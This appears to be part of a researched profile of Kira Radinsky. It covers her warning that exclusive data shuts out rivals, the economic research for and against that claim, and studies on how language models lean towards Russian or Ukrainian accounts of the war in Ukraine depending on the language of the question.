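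Courses about AI can leave out important questions. Technion's *How Do We Teach Children and Teens About AI?* describes a research review of AI-literacy programmes for young people up to 2023. The review found that the programmes mostly taught functional aspects of AI, even in activities described as "critical", and gave less attention to its social and cultural side. For example, a student might learn to build a program that flags patients for a nurse to call, without asking who is missing from the medical records or what happens to the people it fails to flag.

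## What has she said about AI's dangers and how it should be governed?

Radinsky gave her clearest public warning in a 2015 Harvard Business Review article, where she argued that a company with exclusive data can shut rivals out of its market.

MediaPost's *How Data Lords Threaten The Economy* summarises Radinsky's argument that companies build products on data nobody else has, as well as on technology. At first the data creates new business opportunities, but later it keeps new competitors out, and "overall industry competitiveness suffers". "This hurts the economy," she wrote. She named Google as one of the biggest culprits and said that even Microsoft, her former employer and the owner of rival search engine Bing, had felt the effects. The article includes no remedy.

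Web search shows how exclusive data could have this effect. A search engine records which results people click and uses that data to improve its rankings, which attracts more users and produces more clicks. A rival with a better ranking method may still have too few users to learn from. Having fewer users matters most for unusual searches. If one search in ten million is about a particular rare disease, an engine that handles a billion searches a day gets 100 of them, while one that handles ten million gets one.

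*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this kind of loop. Two companies repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation, and data about users makes it cheaper to offer a good product. The market moves towards monopoly "under very mild conditions", after which neither company has much incentive to innovate. Presumably the smaller one expects the leader to match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops investing, and the leader no longer faces serious competition. Under some conditions, the leader can also use its position to dominate a connected market.

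The model supports Radinsky's argument, but it assumes that more data keeps lowering the cost of improving quality. If extra data stops helping beyond a certain point, a smaller rival can catch up.

### Does exclusive data keep rivals out?

Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) argue in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* that data alone rarely protects a company for long. To do so, the data would have to be valuable, rare, and impossible for rivals to copy or replace with something else. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, funded their research.

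They point out that many companies can buy similar data. Acxiom, a data broker, claimed to have information on about 700 million consumers. People also use several online services and leave much the same data on each. This is a good argument about advertising data, but it applies only "where a market for data exists". Google does not sell its full record of searches and clicks, so a new search engine cannot buy it.

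Lambrecht and Tucker also argue that extra data brings diminishing returns. Google reported that it typically used random samples of 0.1% of its available data for analysis. That makes sense for measuring an average. If a company has a billion records and wants to know how often people click an advert, a sample of a million will measure a 10% click rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. But a search that occurs once in a million will appear about once in the sample and about 1,000 times in the full records. So small samples can be enough for many business decisions, but a search engine still benefits from having far more data than its rivals.

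Lambrecht and Tucker think the value of data is limited most by the difficulty of separating causes from coincidences. Their example is a shoe retailer that advertises to people who have already visited its website. Those people were already interested, so the retailer has to withhold the advert from a random group to learn whether it works. A small company can run that experiment too, so Lambrecht and Tucker think skilled staff matter more than the size of a database.

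Their most persuasive evidence is that many newcomers have beaten companies with more data. MySpace overtook Friendster, and Facebook then overtook MySpace. Tinder entered online dating in 2012 with no data and quickly became one of the largest services because it was easier to use. WhatsApp had only 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion.

The WhatsApp example also supports the other side. Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, says in an interview with Parramore, *Giant Tech Firms Plan to Read Your Mind and Control Your Emotions*, that Facebook owned a privacy app whose data revealed that WhatsApp was becoming a threat. WhatsApp did not need much data to enter the market, but data helped Facebook spot a rival and buy it. Lambrecht and Tucker's list of successes also leaves out companies that failed for lack of data, as well as general web search, the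 business behind Radinsky's main example. They make a strong case that data is not an insurmountable barrier everywhere, but a much weaker one that Radinsky was wrong about Google.

### Is data still the main barrier in 2026?

For large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, exclusive data now matters less than Radinsky's article would suggest. Much of that text is on the public web, where many companies can collect it. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. A start-up that uses one gets much of the benefit of the original training without collecting the text or paying for the computing power. Google, the company she blames most, releases a family of such models called Gemma.

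A rival building a new leading model from scratch, however, could have all the public text it wanted and still be unable to afford enough computing power to train on it. Renting capacity spares a start-up from building its own data centre, but most companies still cannot afford the largest training runs. For general-purpose models, computing power and skilled people are probably bigger obstacles than data.

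Data is still a serious barrier where the useful records are private. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that health care companies have strategic reasons to keep data separate and hard to combine. A competitor to Radinsky's own company, Diagnostic Robotics, could download the same open-weight model and rent the same computers, but it would not have Diagnostic Robotics' 60 billion insurance claims. By the reasoning of her 2015 article, those claims could give her company the kind of protection she criticised, unless hospitals and insurers offer similar access to others.

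One possible remedy is to make companies share data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a market does not tip towards monopoly if competitors share what they know about users. Stucke also sees large benefits in sharing, because one researcher's use of data doesn't reduce what others can use. He told Parramore in an interview that hoarding divides AI developers into data "haves" and "have nots".

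Radinsky does not think everyone who can find a use for data should get it. Location records are useful to stalkers, and the US government has bought them to find people who were in the country illegally. Sharing medical records could help a new company compete, but it could also expose patients to more leaks and misuse.

Stucke also doubts that competition alone would fix the problem. If companies earn money by holding people's attention and targeting adverts at them, he expects competition to make them do it more aggressively. He says TikTok's arrival did not improve privacy. Some privacy rules can also strengthen the largest companies. When people opt out of tracking across websites, a newspaper can no longer track its readers after they leave its site, while Facebook can still track everything they do on Facebook. Radinsky's warning about competition therefore covers only part of what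 a regulator would have to decide.

### How can a factually correct answer still take sides?

Another danger of public text is that governments and their supporters can publish large amounts of it to spread their own account of events. Radinsky, who emigrated from Ukraine as a child, has studied how language models describe the war there. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) tested whether models' answers were closer to Russian or Ukrainian accounts in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*.

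They started with neutral English statements about events in the war. They paired each statement with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented descriptions of the event, taken from news outlets and channels on the messaging service Telegram. They then gave the statements to several models with different kinds of prompts and measured how close in meaning each answer was to the two sets of descriptions.

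Measures of this kind usually convert a text into a long list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An answer at a distance of 0.3 from the Russian text and 0.5 from the Ukrainian one leans towards the Russian account. Shabat and colleagues also examined how the answers leaned, using five categories: the framing of the story, emotional manipulation, the credibility given to sources, appeals to group identity, and the choice of place names.

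Each model kept a fairly stable leaning and a typical set of techniques across prompts. Standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect these patterns. Such tests generally check whether the claims in an answer are true, and an answer can take sides without making a false claim. For example, one model might write that Russian forces took Artyomovsk after months of fighting, and another that they captured Bakhmut after destroying most of it. The first uses the Russian name for Bakhmut and leaves out the destruction, but a test that checks each claim separately would find no error.

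An answer can be closer to one side's account without being propaganda. If Ukrainian reports of an atrocity are accurate and Russian reports deny it, a truthful answer will be closer to the Ukrainian reports, and an answer exactly halfway between them would be misleading. The measure is therefore more useful for finding a leaning than for judging whether it is justified, which still requires checking the evidence about each event. Style could also affect the distances. If one side's texts came mostly from newspapers and the other's from informal Telegram posts, a model that writes like a newspaper might appear to favour the first side.

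Shabat and colleagues conclude that developers need evaluations designed for particular conflicts. This recommendation is about testing and does not commit Radinsky to supporting any law on what models may say.

### Does the language of the question matter?

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that a model's stance on the war also depends on the language of the question. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. He repeated each question ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 answers. He then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so scores can range from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (most pro-Russian).

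| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango | −27.3 |

The combined answers favoured Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but by very different amounts. Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official. Answers were relatively more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries where the public liked Russia more, with a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries. They were more favourable to Ukraine in the languages of countries that had given it more aid for the size of their economies, with a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors.

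Some of this pattern may reflect how well the models handle each language. Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic, has little text for a model to learn from. Suppose a model handles a question well and gives pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 and pro-Ukrainian ones 80, for a score of −60. If it handles the translation poorly and gives more cautious ratings of 35 and 65, the score rises to −30 without any Russian influence. This explanation is much weaker for Russian, which has plenty of text, so the 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian is stronger evidence of a political difference.

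Chupilkin suggests that wartime messages spread through many languages, enter the training text and reappear in models' answers, but he did not trace any message through the training data. A study published in Nature, which Hendrix (2026) covered in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, provides some evidence for this mechanism from China. According to Chupilkin, the study found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material can change a model's answers.

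Adapting a model for a particular country may not solve the problem. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models that shared a base but were trained further for different linguistic communities. It asked them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason to test a model in every language its users speak, whichever community it was adapted for.

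### Regulation, superintelligence and existential risk

I found much less from Radinsky on the wider dangers of AI. A Hebrew web search on AI's dangers and regulation and a news search for her name turned up no dated statement from her on AI regulation, privacy or bias in medical software. I also found none on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or existential risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). The searches were brief and did not include an English query on superintelligence or existential risk, so they are too limited to show what she thinks.

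CTech lists five stories about her from 2019 to 2022, none with a headline about AI's dangers or regulation. The last appeared in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the public debate that followed.

She may have discussed these subjects in recorded interviews since then. Technion's *For Israel* lists an October 2024 podcast with her, *Predicting the Unpredictable*, and This Week in IsraelTech promoted another in September 2026. The Technion notice for her 2021 interview with Israel's public broadcaster includes the question of "how far can one go in the field", which could refer to ethical or technical limits.

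She received a second Israel Defense Prize in 2018, but the award does not show which military uses of AI she would allow or how much risk of wrongly flagging innocent people she would accept.

Radinsky has been a director of Nebius, the AI computing company, since August 2024, and her current term runs until its 2027 annual meeting. Limits on large training runs could reduce demand for the company's services, while public funding for AI computing could increase it. This interest is relevant to any comments she makes on such policies, but it cannot have affected her 2015 article, which came nine years before she joined the board.

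She also sat on the board of the Israel Securities Authority from 2017 to 2020, according to her Technion profile. The authority regulates Israel's securities markets, mainly to protect investors. The position gave her experience inside a regulator, but in a field mainly concerned with financial disclosure and fair trading.
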